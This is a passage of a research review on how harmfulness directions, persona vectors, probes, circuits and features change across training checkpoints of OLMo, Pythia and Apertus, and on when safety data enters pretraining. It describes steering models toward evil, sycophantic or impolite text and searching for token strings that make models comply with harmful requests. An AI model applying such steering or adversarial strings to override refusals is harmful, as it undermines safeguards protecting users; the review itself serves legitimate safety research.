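The team then tried prompts from other datasets. Some early checkpoints still scored surprisingly well, so shared vocabulary with the training prompts wasn't the only cue. The most informative test used matched pairs in which the harmless prompt keeps the sentence structure of the harmful one, such as the invented pair "Explain how to pick a lock to rob a house" and "Explain how to pick a colour to paint a house". On these pairs the untrained model was near chance, and AUROC then rose fairly steadily. An earlier draft, *harmfulness directions in olmo*, reports starting values of roughly 0.5 to 0.7. When the harmless prompts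 also had different phrasing, early scores were high again because sentence structure was again a cue.

A control with random labels revealed another problem. Pace and colleagues shuffled the "safe" and "unsafe" labels 20 times and built a direction from each shuffle. The average AUROC was 0.51, as expected, but at later checkpoints individual shuffles could score very high or very low. If 52% of the prompts labelled unsafe happen to be harmful, against 48% of those labelled safe, the difference between the two groups' average activations contains 4% of the true harmfulness direction, plus noise. AUROC depends only on ranking, so the direction's length doesn't affect its score. Late in training, the activations for harmful prompts and for harmless prompts each cluster more tightly, which reduces the noise and lets that 4% dominate.

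### Jumps at stage boundaries

On the rewritten prompts, AUROC changed sharply around steps 80,000 and 200,000 of pretraining, and again at the starts of mid-training and the long-context stage. Nothing in the training recipe changed at steps 80,000 or 200,000, so AUROC can jump without a new stage, and the last two jumps may not be effects of late training.

The study's last pretraining checkpoint is step 900,000 of about 1.41 million, so comparing it with mid-training checkpoints also captures any changes from the final 36% of pretraining. Ettinger and colleagues used a cosine schedule and stretched its second half to fit the data, which puts the learning rate at about 30% of its peak at step 900,000. It then fell to 10% before climbing back to about 68% by step 1,000 of mid-training.

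The five checkpoints within mid-training are better suited to separating the effect of the learning rate from that of a change in data mix. They share one mix, while the learning rate falls by about five sixths between steps 1,000 and 40,000. If a direction rotates between those steps, the cause could be the falling learning rate or further training on the same mix, but not a change of mix. Pace and colleagues have published their directions, so anyone can measure whether they rotate.

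They also calculated the cosine similarity between the directions from every pair of checkpoints. The matrix has three blocks of high similarity: early and middle pretraining, late pretraining up to the base model, and post-training. The team notes that the boundaries fall among evenly spaced checkpoints. The spacing changes where mid-training begins, so if that is right, the first boundary lies inside pretraining and mid-training didn't create a block of its own. The largest single shift came with supervised fine-tuning, appeared in every harm category, and persisted through the rest of post-training.

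The team also took directions from several checkpoints and measured their AUROC at all the others. Directions from steps 1,000 and 10,000 worked across pretraining but worked less well on the post-trained models. Directions from about step 80,000 onward, or 6% of the way through pretraining, also carried over to the post-trained models. This test used the original prompts, so their wording may have helped the directions carry over.

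### Steering the assistant with older directions

Pace and colleagues then added directions from six checkpoints to the final assistant's activations. They counted refusals on an even mix of harmful and harmless questions, of which the unmodified assistant refused about 31%. Directions from the earliest checkpoints made the modified assistant's answers incoherent, and scaling these directions to the size of the activations didn't give reliable control. Pretraining directions from about step 100,000 onward changed the refusal rate modestly and in the expected way, while post-training directions had large effects even at low strength.

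Pushing towards harmfulness sometimes drove refusals close to 100%, so the assistant refused harmless questions too. Pushing the other way lowered refusals only a little. The team concludes that perceived harm is only one of the reasons the model refuses. Refusal is therefore an indirect test of these directions, since a direction could represent harm well without controlling refusal.

### Persona vectors from pretraining

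Moskvoretskii and colleagues studied four traits: evil, sycophantic (agreeing with people whatever the facts), impolite and humorous. Base models don't reliably follow instructions, so the team described a character named Alex who had the trait or its opposite, and let the model continue a sentence about what Alex would do. Another model scored each continuation from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence. The team kept those that passed both thresholds and calculated

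v = h̄⁺ − h̄⁻

where h̄⁺ is the average activation over continuations that express the trait, and h̄⁻ is the average over those that express its opposite. To steer, they changed each activation h to

h + c × μ × v / ‖v‖

Here μ is the average length of the steered model's activations, and c is the strength. If μ is 20 and c is 0.5, the push has a length of 10. Scaling the push by μ makes checkpoints comparable even when their activations differ greatly in length.

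OLMo 3 couldn't write usable continuations at steps 1,000 and 2,000. At step 3,000, within the first 0.22% of pretraining by the paper's count, vectors extracted from the checkpoint already raised its evil score by 9.7 points, its sycophantic score by 12.1 and its impolite score by 16.9. Humour took much longer and gained only 8.9 points at the end of pretraining. Random directions and vectors built from shuffled labels had far smaller effects, so the results depend on the content of the vectors. The method needs fluent text, so the traits could have been present even earlier.

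The earliest vectors affect the post-trained assistant too little to support, in any practical sense, the paper's conclusion that early vectors still steer it. The evil vector from step 3,000 raised the assistant's evil score by 0.09 points out of 100, while the vector from the released base model raised it by 11.3. Impolite vectors had no significant effect on the assistant until about halfway through pretraining. Sycophantic vectors carried over best. The one from step 3,000 raised the assistant's sycophancy score by 4.7 points, and the one from the released base model raised it by 7.1.

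This fits the harmfulness results better than it appears from the two papers' summaries, because a direction found early in training can work on the checkpoint it came from and still be of little use on the finished assistant.

The team repeated the study on Apertus 8B, whose first public checkpoint comes after 210 billion tokens, 1.4% of its training. Vectors from that checkpoint already steered the model towards evil and impolite text. The impolite vector also worked on the Apertus assistant, with a gain of 9.4 points, compared with 28.7 for the vector from the final base model. The evil results are harder to compare because the team used a steering strength of 0.6 for the earliest vectors and 0.3 for later ones. The evil vector with the largest effect on the assistant (9.2 points) came from the second checkpoint and was used at the higher strength.

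### Mid-training and persona vectors

The paper's "midtraining" group includes vectors from every checkpoint after 5 trillion tokens, even the last pretraining checkpoint, so the results for individual checkpoints are more useful. The table shows how much each vector raises the trait score when it steers its own checkpoint, and when it steers a later version that Ai2 trained on pairs of better and worse answers.

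| Trait | Model steered | Vector from end of pretraining | Vector from end of mid-training | Vector from released base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evil | Own checkpoint | 19.0 | 10.7 | 16.5 |
| Evil | Preference-trained model | 9.8 | 7.6 | 12.6 |
| Sycophantic | Own checkpoint | 30.4 | 36.2 | 16.2 |
| Sycophantic | Preference-trained model | 13.3 | 8.7 | 7.7 |
| Impolite | Own checkpoint | 32.0 | 42.2 | 38.1 |
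| Impolite | Preference-trained model | 13.0 | 10.7 | 10.3 |
| Humorous | Own checkpoint | 8.9 | 5.7 | 5.3 |
| Humorous | Preference-trained model | 1.1 | 0.9 | 3.2 |

The persona vectors for all four traits carried over to the preference-trained model somewhat less well after mid-training. This could be a real effect, but the results vary a lot between checkpoints for no obvious reason. Early in pretraining, for instance, the evil vector's effect on its own checkpoint fell from 19.3 at step 9,000 to 11.5 at step 10,000, then rose to 20.0 at step 15,000. The changes around mid-training are of similar size, so they are weak evidence that mid-training strengthens or weakens persona vectors.

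The directions themselves also seem to have settled by then. Moskvoretskii and colleagues plotted the vectors from all checkpoints in two dimensions, and the last few lie close together. Most of the movement happened early in pretraining.

### How a direction can turn and still steer

At the earliest usable checkpoint, the cosine similarity between a persona vector and its counterpart in the released base model was only about 0.3, which puts them about 73 degrees apart. The similarity rose steadily afterwards. At a similarity of 0.3, a push of length 10 along the early direction moves the activations by 3 along the final direction and by 9.5 at right angles to it. If only movement along the final direction affects behaviour, the early vector has 30% of the final one's strength. Tripling the push would nearly make up for this, but it would also triple the sideways movement, which could make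 the text incoherent.

When the team steered the final Apertus base model at a fixed strength, the vectors from the first checkpoint had 20% of the final vector's effect for evil, 46% for impolite and 61% for sycophantic. On the OLMo 3 assistant, the earliest evil vector had less than 1% of the final vector's effect. The two results are hard to compare because trait scores may stay near zero until steering is strong enough, and because the assistant, unlike the Apertus base model, had been through post-training.

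A model may also respond similarly to several different directions. If a behaviour depends on the sum of two numbers, pushes along (1, 0) and (0, 1) work equally well even though their cosine similarity is 0. In OLMo 3, evil vectors taken from character descriptions, dialogues and stories had cosine similarities below 0.5 with one another, yet all steered the model towards evil text. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) reports that methods whose directions were almost at right angles produced similar steered behaviour on most tasks.

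High similarity between steering vectors doesn't guarantee that they will change behaviour either. In *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026), vectors for Qwen-3.5 9B had similarities of 0.30 to 0.64 with one another but did not affect behaviour.

Some of the apparent change in direction may be noise. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) compares steering vectors from small samples with vectors from 500 pairs of examples. With 100 pairs, most datasets gave a similarity above 0.9. If noise shrinks with sample size in the usual way, a dataset that reaches 0.9 with 100 pairs would reach only about 0.55 with ten. Moskvoretskii and colleagues started with 100 continuations per trait and discarded many at early checkpoints, so a similarity of 0.3 probably overstates how much the underlying direction later changed.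 Each checkpoint also generated its own continuations, so the text used to compute the vectors changed along with the model.

### Readable directions that did not steer

Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, reports what looks like the opposite result. The study covers six Pythia models, from 160 million to 12 billion weights, at eight checkpoints from step 1,000 to the end of training. In four kinds of controlled question, a logistic-regression probe could read the target property almost perfectly from the first checkpoint, with an AUROC of at least 0.99. Xun then added the probe's direction to the activations and measured the change in

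answer score = score of the correct token − highest score of any other token

and compared this with the effect of random directions of the same length. In 43 of the 48 combinations of model and checkpoint, the probe direction did no better or worse than the random ones, within two standard deviations. Four of the other five were negative and came from the first 2,000 steps. The only positive one, in the 12B model at step 8,000, had vanished by step 16,000. About two of 48 results would fall outside this range by chance, so the exceptions deserve little weight.

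A smaller test on two OLMo 2 models gave the same general pattern, which Xun rates as weak support. Pythia can also be steered. Ravulapalli and Chadha more than doubled Pythia 1.4B's accuracy on their task by pushing its activations towards a probe's choice, so the disagreement probably comes more from the methods and tasks than from the models.

| | Pace and colleagues | Moskvoretskii and colleagues | Xun |
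|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | Difference of averages over prompts | Difference of averages over the model's own text | Logistic-regression probe |
| Size of the push | Multiples of the direction, or scaled to the activations | 0.3 to 0.75 of the average activation length in OLMo 3 | Length 1 in the main results |
| Behaviour measured | Refusal | Trait score of the generated text | Score of one answer token |
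| Model steered | Final assistant | Own checkpoint and later models | Own checkpoint |

The size of the push may matter most. If activations have a length of 50, a persona vector with a strength of 0.5 moves them by 25, while Xun's standard push moves them by 1. Xun found no effect at other strengths either, but a weak push could still explain this unless some of those strengths were large compared with the activations.

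The size of a fixed push relative to the activations also changes during training. In Pythia 12B, the typical component of the activations along the probe direction grew from 0.038 at step 1,000 to 2.16 at the end. A push of length 1 was about 26 times that component at first and less than half of it by the end. Xun divides the steering effect by this component and interprets the tiny ratio as a sign that the model uses the property less and less. But the ratio would fall as the component grew, even if the push's effect stayed the same.

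Measurement noise limits the result for large models too. No push of length 1 changed the answer score by more than 0.016, which is below the noise floor for both the 6.9B model (0.029) and the 12B (0.033), so these effects are unresolved by Xun's rule.

The type of direction could also contribute. A probe aims to separate two classes, so it favours numbers that vary little within each class. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) gives the standard formula for such a direction:

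w ∝ Σ⁻¹ × (difference of averages)

where Σ describes how the activations vary within each class. Suppose the class averages differ by (2, 1), and the variances within each class are 4 for the first number and 0.25 for the second. The probe direction is then (0.5, 4), which relies almost entirely on the second number. If the model's behaviour depends on the first, a push along the difference of averages is about seven times as effective as an equally long push along the probe.

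Evidence on how often this matters is mixed. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) found that differences of averages classified statements about as accurately as logistic regression but influenced the model's output more. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), the similarity between the two kinds of direction was 0.94 to 0.99 when the classes separated well and 0.80 when the classes overlapped. Xun's classes separated very well, so the choice of probe may not explain much of the difference.

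A weak probe is an unlikely explanation. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) found that removing directions with probe scores of 0.63 and 0.71 didn't change behaviour, but removing one with a score of 0.78 did. Xun's probes scored far above 0.78.

The findings therefore don't directly contradict each other. Xun's work is good evidence that an accurate probe doesn't by itself provide a way to control the model, and the early checkpoints in both OLMo 3 studies also support this. But Xun's work is weak evidence that no direction could have steered Pythia. Testing the persona method on Pythia, or Xun's questions on OLMo 3 with pushes scaled to the activations, would resolve more of the dispute.

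### Early structure and later movement

Within the first few thousand steps, the directions for violence and non-violent crime were already close to the general harmfulness direction, while the privacy direction was much further away. This order lasted into the final assistant. Some of it was visible even with random weights, so shared words probably explain part of it. According to the earlier draft, the lengths of the directions had mostly settled by steps 100,000 to 200,000.

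In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) found that moral directions also settled early in the same OLMo 3 7B run. Their similarity to the fully trained version was 0.869 at step 1,000 and 0.999 by the end of pretraining. Supervised fine-tuning then lowered the similarity to 0.757, a turn of about 41 degrees, and later post-training barely changed the directions. Pace and colleagues also saw a large shift at this point. The early similarity is much higher than for persona vectors, perhaps because the moral directions come from the same fixed texts at every checkpoint.

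Late training of the base model can still turn a direction noticeably. Over 13 checkpoints of the long-context stage, the cosine similarity between the base model's early version of a refusal direction and its final form rose from 0.93 to 1.0, a turn of about 22 degrees. During this stage the learning rate rose and fell while the model trained on longer documents, so the measurement can't separate their effects.

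Pythia has no late data mix, so it provides a partial test of annealing alone. Its learning rate fell between step 64,000 and the end of training, but steering with Xun's probe directions did not consistently improve over that period across the six models. Because the steering changes were small, this result is little evidence about persona vectors, but it gives no sign that annealing makes steering more effective along directions that probes can read.

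Directions from late pretraining carried over better to the OLMo 3 assistant than those from the first few thousand steps. Most of the improvement came before mid-training. The evil vector's effect on the assistant rose from 1.0 points at 1.25 trillion tokens to 8.0 at the end of pretraining, and was 7.9 after mid-training. Moskvoretskii and colleagues suggest that developers should try to shape harmful traits during pretraining, an idea that experiments with safety data test more directly. For these traits, directions from the end of pretraining are much the same as those from the end of mid-training. Older directions most need rechecking after supervised fine-tuning.

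## Circuits and features tracked across checkpoints

A probe or steering vector tests one direction at a time. Researchers follow circuits and sparse features from checkpoint to checkpoint to find out whether training changes how a model produces its answers. Most of this work stops before mid-training or uses Pythia. One exception is *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026), which includes two annealed checkpoints of OLMo 2 1B. After the anneal, the model used the same components more consistently on one task and less consistently on another.

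### Factual recall in OLMo 7B

In *Time Course MechInterp*, Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) studied how OLMo 7B, a predecessor of OLMo 2, recalls facts such as "Canada has the capital city of Ottawa". They used 160 facts covering ten relations, three of which have a person's name as the answer.

For each token, they traced what they call information flow routes. The method starts at the model's output and works backward through the network, keeping only the connections that contribute more than a set threshold. The attention heads and feed-forward layers that remain form the circuit for that token. Because the method doesn't require removing components one at a time, it takes little enough compute to repeat on dozens of checkpoints. It doesn't work on Pythia, whose attention and feed-forward layers run in parallel.

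The team then gave each attention head the broadest role it qualified for:

| Role | The head appears in more than 10% of circuits for |
|---|---|
| General | All tokens in the sentences |
| Entity | Subjects and answers |
| Relation-answer | Answers to one relation, such as capitals |
| Fact-answer | The answer to one fact |

Heads that met none of these conditions counted as inactive. The number of active heads grew from 113 to 423 out of 1,024 over training. General heads increased from 94 to 233, relation-answer heads from 8 to 78, and fact-answer heads from 11 to 99. The model began with mostly general heads and added specialised ones later.

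Hakimi and colleagues also estimated how often heads switch roles between neighbouring snapshots:

P(A → B) = moves from A to B / all transitions out of A, including staying in A

The probability of a switch is the share of heads in one role that have moved to another by the next snapshot, so it is 0.3 if 30 of 100 fact-answer heads become inactive. Heads often moved between the inactive and fact-answer roles, in both directions. Specialised heads tended to become more general, while general heads mostly kept their role or became relation-answer heads. Layers 10 to 18 were the most stable.

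All 32 feed-forward layers stayed active, and most had a general role. Around steps 35,000 to 40,000, when accuracy passed 80%, many became relation-answer layers, but specialised layers usually returned to a general role. The threshold for these layers was 90%, so their roles can't be compared directly with the heads' roles.

Fact-answer heads changed the most. The overlap between the final model's set and the set at the last earlier snapshot was only 0.2 (shared heads divided by all heads in either set). The 40 earlier snapshots cover only 20 to 838 billion tokens, and the final model had seen 2,731 billion. The gap contains 69% of training, including any decay at the end, so the comparison can't show whether the heads changed late in training or whether decay caused the change. The switching probabilities are even less informative about late training, because at most one of the 40 transitions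 extends past 838 billion tokens.

Some of the turnover is probably also noise, because when a fact's answer is a single token, one connection crossing the threshold can change whether a head counts as a fact-answer head.

### Circuits before and after an anneal

Several well-known circuits appear long before any late phase of training. In the three models covered by *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026), each with about a billion weights, the circuits for attending to the previous token and for continuing a repeated sequence formed within the first 0.3% to 2.1% of training. More complex circuits can take longer. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026), OLMo 2 7B could already copy a repeated label at 42 billion tokens, and by the 630-billion-token checkpoint it could also retrieve a label used only once. All the OLMo checkpoints tested come from the first stage of training, so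 they can't show whether annealing later changes the circuit.

Li and Subramani's work comes closer to testing this. For each prompt, they estimated how much the answer would change if a component's activation came from a slightly altered prompt, and kept the highest-scoring components as that prompt's circuit. Components that recur across prompts form the task's circuit. They then measured

reuse = average of (components shared with the task's circuit / components in the prompt's circuit)

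If a prompt's circuit has 20 components and 15 belong to the task's circuit, reuse for that prompt is 75%.

They applied this to eight first-stage checkpoints of OLMo 2 1B and two from anneals on about 51 billion tokens of curated data. Reuse was highest within the first 32 billion tokens of pretraining and then declined. After the anneals, it rose to 30–33% on a multiple-choice task about an object's colour but fell to 7% on a task that requires working out which of two people receives something.

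Accuracy rose over the same period, from 2% to 37% on addition, from 27% to 60% on easy science questions and from 38% to 98% on the colour task. This makes the circuits hard to compare. For example, the model could barely add before the anneal, so its "addition circuit" mostly produced wrong answers. The learning rate and data also changed together, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

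Given the limits of the method, a moderate change in a circuit after annealing is weak evidence that the model now solves the task differently. Across five other models, removing a task's own circuit hurt accuracy only 0.7 percentage points more on average than removing a different task's circuit, under the main scoring method. A second scoring method found quite different circuits. The two methods' circuits for the same task had an overlap of 0.23, lower than the 0.56 overlap between the main method's circuits for different tasks.

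Circuits made of individual neurons were much more specific to their tasks. Removing a task's own neurons lowered performance on that task by about 29 points more than removing another task's neurons did, although few neurons recurred across prompts. This supports Hakimi and colleagues' caution that feed-forward layers may look general partly because each one contains so many neurons.

*Tracing LLM Bias across Training* also includes checkpoints from mid-training, but its results are very different from those on arithmetic. Overall bias scores in OLMo 2 rose early in pretraining and stayed roughly stable through mid-training. To locate the activations behind the bias, the researchers added noise to the words naming a group, which weakened the model's preference for stereotyped sentences. They then restored one activation at a time and calculated

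share recovered = (restored preference − noisy preference) / (clean preference − noisy preference)

If the preference is 0.10 without noise, 0.04 with noise and 0.07 after an activation is restored, that activation recovers half of what the noise removed. In OLMo 2 1B, the pattern of recovery across layers was very similar in the last mid-training checkpoint and the final assistant. Activations from either model also restored the preference in the other about as well as the other model's own activations did.

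This is good evidence that post-training left the mechanism for these biases largely intact. It doesn't show what the anneal did, because both models had already been through it. The result also may not apply to other concepts, since harmfulness directions in OLMo 3 shifted sharply during supervised fine-tuning.

### One set of features for several checkpoints

Circuits show which components matter, and sparse features can show what a model represents at a given layer. Features from separately trained autoencoders are hard to compare because each autoencoder learns its own set. In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) avoided this problem by training crosscoders on middle-layer activations from two or three checkpoints at once.

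For each token, the crosscoder combines the activations from all the checkpoints into one set of feature strengths. Each feature has a separate direction at every checkpoint. Training minimises

loss = Σ_c ‖x_c − x̂_c‖² + Σ_c Σ_i fᵢ ‖dᵢ,c‖

Here x_c is the activation at checkpoint c, x̂_c is the crosscoder's reconstruction of it, fᵢ is the strength of feature i, and dᵢ,c is that feature's direction at checkpoint c. The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises using many features, and the penalty grows with the length of their directions. For example, a feature with a strength of 2 and directions of length 1, 1 and 0 adds 4 to the loss. It contributes nothing to the reconstruction at the third checkpoint, so it counts as absent there.

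A long direction doesn't prove that the model uses the feature. Bayazit and colleagues therefore estimated each feature's indirect effect, which is how much the model's preference for the correct verb over the wrong one would change if the feature were set to zero. They compared checkpoints using

relative indirect effect at c = |IE_c| / Σ_k |IE_k|

where the sum runs over all the checkpoints in the crosscoder. These are some of the scores for Pythia 1B:

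| Feature | Text that activates it | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1067 | The word piece "ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| 3852 | The word piece "man" | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.46 |
| 10523 | Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| 6746 | Nouns formed from verbs, such as "reactions" | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| 14623 | Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

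Just over half of feature 1067's total effect came at the first checkpoint. By the end of training, its effect had fallen to about 28% of its size at that checkpoint. Overall, importance shifted from features for particular word pieces to features for grammatical categories. This shift continued after accuracy had levelled off above 90% at about 4 billion tokens, so features can keep changing while a benchmark score stays flat.

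The relative scores ignore the sign of the effect, so a feature that helps at one checkpoint and does equal harm at another gets the same score at both. Features may also have larger effects overall as a model becomes more confident, which would shift many features' scores toward later checkpoints even if their relative importance stayed the same.

The checkpoints are also too far apart to isolate annealing. For Pythia, the last two checkpoints were at 4 billion tokens, soon after the warm-up, and at the end of training, when the learning rate had fallen to a tenth of its peak. For the original OLMo 1B, they were at 33 billion and 3 trillion tokens. About 99% of each model's training lies between these two checkpoints, and neither set includes one from just before a final phase.

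Crosscoders could also compare checkpoints immediately before and after an anneal. Their reconstruction errors were larger when the checkpoints were further apart in training, so two checkpoints separated by only 50 billion tokens late in training should be relatively easy to compare.

### Matching features from separate autoencoders

In *Features have life history. And we should care*, Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026) trained separate autoencoders at seven checkpoints of Pythia 160M and 410M, on four layers of each model. To match features between neighbouring checkpoints, they compared when each one was active across 20,000 token positions and accepted only matches with a correlation of at least 0.5.

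Survival depended heavily on how broadly a feature responded to text at step 1,000.

| Features at step 1,000 | Survived to the end, 160M | Survived to the end, 410M |
|---|---|---|
| Broadest quarter | 43% | 38% |
| Narrowest quarter | 0.6% | 0.4% |

A feature had to be matched five times in a row to survive. If the chance of a match were the same each time, 43% survival would mean an 84% chance at each step, and 0.6% survival would mean 36%. Some features that seem to disappear may simply not have been matched. Autoencoders trained on the same activations with different random seeds learn partly different features. If only 60% of features matched between such autoencoders, 8% would remain after five steps even if the model's features had not changed. Matching two autoencoders trained on the same checkpoint would show how many of the disappearances this explains.

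The team identified about 50 persistent features in each model, most of them already present by step 1,000. Removing these from the 410M model raised its loss by 0.52, compared with 0.14 for similarly placed features that hadn't persisted. The difference was less certain in the 160M model, where the increases were 0.90 and 0.57 with overlapping confidence intervals. Almost all of the 0.90 increase came from 19 features that were hard to interpret, many of which responded to fragments of encoded characters. Removing the 32 clearer ones barely changed the loss. An audit of only the interpretable features would have missed most of this set's contribution to text prediction.

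The persistent features' activity patterns settled early, but their directions kept changing. When Stecher and colleagues put the directions from step 1,000 into the final autoencoders, the loss rose by 0.96 in the smaller model and 0.61 in the larger one. Removing the features raised it slightly less. A feature can therefore respond to much the same text throughout training even though its early direction stops working in the model. Similarly, the earliest persona vectors had little effect on the OLMo 3 assistant.

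Late in training, between steps 80,000 and 120,000, the number of active features in the last layer of Pythia 160M fell abruptly from 612 to 39, although the model's overall loss kept falling. Training the autoencoder on ten times as much data gave almost the same number of features, so too little autoencoder training doesn't explain the drop. The last layer sampled in the 410M model had no similar drop.

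New kinds of text can't have caused the collapse in Pythia. Its learning rate fell from about 47% to 16% of the peak over those steps, which may have contributed. But one model's collapse during a continuous decay is weak evidence of a general effect, especially since a larger model on the same type of schedule did not collapse.

### Changes in the unembedding matrix

The unembedding matrix also changes during training. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, show that this can make a model seem to learn something later than it did. If h is the final activation and w is a token's row in the matrix, the token's score is h · w, and between two checkpoints it changes by

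Δh · w + h · Δw + Δh · Δw

Suppose the activation h goes from (1, 0) to (1, 1) and the row w from (0.2, 0.4) to (0.3, 0.6). The score, h · w, rises from 0.2 to 0.9. Changing only h would raise it by 0.4, and changing only w would raise it by 0.1. The remaining 0.2 comes from the interaction between the two changes.

Early in training, a probe can do much better than the model itself. At step 512, a probe on Pythia 6.9B's final activations could tell almost perfectly whether a sentence needed a singular or plural verb, but the model's own choice of verb was no better than chance. Training then adjusted the unembedding matrix to use this information. He et al. found the largest reorganisation between steps 512 and about 1,600 (0.4% to 1.1% of the way through training) in all three Pythia models they tested.

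One experiment tested whether the learning rate affects when features peak, using small models with 31 million weights that differed only in the learning rate of the unembedding matrix. Each fourfold increase halved the step at which a typical feature of the matrix peaked, from 128 to 64 to 32. Final losses differed by at most 0.06. Because the data stayed the same, the experiment isolates an effect of the learning rate, but it covers only early development and has one run per setting.

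The team also fitted an autoencoder to the rows of Pythia 160M's final unembedding matrix. It reconstructed that matrix well but failed on early checkpoints. An autoencoder can rebuild a row only from the directions it has learned. If a row points along (1, 0) early in training and (0, 1) at the end, an autoencoder that has learned only the second direction can't reconstruct any of the early row. The experiment used weights, but an autoencoder for activations could fail for the same reason, which could make a feature seem missing from an earlier checkpoint when only its direction has changed.

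He and colleagues solved this with a crosscoder that has separate directions for each of 32 checkpoints. For Pythia 160M, it explained 92% of the variation in the rows while using about 1.2% of its features for each row. They also interpolated between neighbouring checkpoints to estimate directions for later checkpoints that they had left out of the crosscoder's training. These estimates worked almost as well as the directions learned for the included checkpoints, so the matrix seems to have changed fairly smoothly from step 10,000 onward.

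Step 116,000 of Pythia 1B was an exception, as its matrix fitted poorly with those of the checkpoints on either side. Comparing only that checkpoint with an earlier one could have made an isolated irregularity look like a lasting late change.

All 32 OLMo 2 7B checkpoints in this work come from the first stage, so it does not measure the effect of the anneal. Researchers could extend it by combining pre-anneal activations with the post-anneal unembedding matrix, and vice versa. This would show whether a new answer came from the activations, the matrix or both.

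### Jacobian lenses for OLMo 3

The public dataset *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training* contains Jacobian-lens measurements from 24 checkpoints, spanning pretraining and the later stages of mid-training and long-context extension. A Jacobian lens estimates how a small change in the activations at one layer affects those at a later layer. The estimate is the earlier change multiplied by the Jacobian, a matrix averaged over many tokens.

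For every checkpoint, the dataset gives the result of applying the transpose of J at layer 20 to the same 32 random directions. For a later direction v, this produces

Jᵀv = the direction at layer 20 that most increases the later activation along v

Comparing Jᵀv directly between models overstates their similarity, because the residual stream carries much of each activation forward unchanged. Even with random weights, a model's Jᵀv had a cosine similarity of 0.509 to the trained model's. Subtracting v from Jᵀv removes this shared part and lowers the similarity to 0.008.

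With that correction, the dataset's description reports steady movement in one direction over training. It gives no breakdown by stage, so it doesn't show whether the model changed faster during mid-training than before. Calculating this would require allowing for noise, since two sets of 25 prompts gave a similarity of 0.987 at the same checkpoint, and two checkpoints 1,814 steps apart late in training had a similarity of 0.9735.

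The data could show a jump at the start of mid-training, but not whether the new text or the renewed rise in the learning rate caused it. Researchers also can't use them to track a particular concept, because the 32 directions are random and the full matrices are available only for the final model. To track truth or harmfulness, they would have to recompute the lens for those directions at each checkpoint.

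## Safety data introduced at different points in pretraining

The persona and harmfulness directions in OLMo 3 took shape early in pretraining, so safety data might work best if it is introduced early too. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* Models trained on safety data from the start separated safe and harmful text best, but they were not the safest under ordinary sampling.

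### Four starting points

The team trained models with 1.7 billion weights on 600 billion tokens of educational web pages, programming questions, mathematics and synthetic text. They added safety data at the start, after 20% of the tokens, after 60%, or never. Each run used only safe text until they added the safety data.

The safety data came from an earlier project, *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025). That project used a language model to rewrite harmful web pages so that they kept the facts but explained the danger, and to turn the worst pages into conversations in which an assistant refuses a request. It also marked harmful pages by inserting a special tag with a 5% chance at each token position. Sam and colleagues trained one set of models with all three kinds of data and another without the tags.

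SafeBeam uses the tags to generate text more safely. It keeps ten candidate continuations at a time and discards the half that are most likely, by the model's predictions, to be followed by the tag.

### Safety at three stages

The team first had the base models complete the beginnings of harmful texts. Under ordinary sampling, the safest models were those whose training included safety data from the 20% or 60% point onward, and the least safe was the model trained without it. With SafeBeam, introducing the safety data earliest worked best. Both patterns held after instruction tuning, when the team tested the models on four standard sets of harmful requests.

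They then fine-tuned the models for one pass through the GSM8K mathematics problems. Even harmless training like this can weaken a model's refusals, and the differences between starting points were clearest after it. SafeBeam again did best with the earliest start. For ordinary sampling, the paper gives the best starting point as 20% to 60% in the abstract, about 20% in the results section, and 0% or 20% in the conclusion.

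Sam and colleagues plot the attack success rates but don't list the values. Their error bands for ordinary sampling show variation across repeated samples from the same models, so a second pretraining run could change the order of the 0%, 20% and 60% models. The finding that some safety data works better than none is better supported, since it appeared at more than one stage and fits earlier work.

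An adversarial test complicates the case for starting early. The team searched for token strings that made each model comply when added to a harmful request. With SafeBeam, the 20% and 60% models resisted these attacks better than the 0% model. Under ordinary sampling, timing made no noticeable difference.

### How well safe and harmful text separate

Sam and colleagues fitted a logistic-regression probe to each model's activations at the last token of a web page to predict whether GPT-4o-mini had labelled the page safe or unsafe. They fitted the probe on 500 pages of each kind, tested it on a balanced set of other pages, and repeated this with five seeds.

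An earlier start improved AUROC only slightly without the tags and more with them. Among the models with tags, the 0% model had the highest AUROC. The first and middle layers showed similar trends, though the final layer separated the pages best. As with attack success, the paper gives the AUROC values only in graphs.

The tags may explain much of the larger effect. A model trained on tagged pages has to predict the tag after harmful text, and the final layer's activations feed directly into that prediction. If the model gives the tag a probability of 5% after harmful text and 0.01% after safe text, the log-probabilities differ by ln 500, or about 6.2, which a linear probe on the final layer could easily pick up. Developers may find this signal useful, but it is close to what they trained the model to produce. Removing the tag's direction from the activations before fitting the probe would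 show how much separation between harmful and safe text remains.

The probe results also don't predict which model behaves most safely. The 0% model separated the pages best, but the 20% and 60% base models completed fewer harmful prompts under ordinary sampling. SafeBeam's benefit from introducing safety data at the start of pretraining is less surprising, because it uses the model's tag predictions directly.

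### Amount of data and learning rate

A model that gets safety data earlier in pretraining also trains on more of it. Sam and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't hold the number of safety tokens equal. If safety data made up a constant share of the mix after it was introduced, the 0% model trained on 2.5 times as many safety tokens as the 60% model.

The learning rate is less of a problem, because it should have been at its peak when safety data entered at 20% and at 60%. The team copied the training settings of SmolLM2, a small open model. *SmolLM2* (2025) describes a WSD schedule that warms up over 2,000 steps to 5 × 10⁻⁴ and decays over the last 10% of training, and Mo and colleagues list its final rate as zero. In the 0% run, the data entered during the warm-up, which took less than 1% of the tokens.

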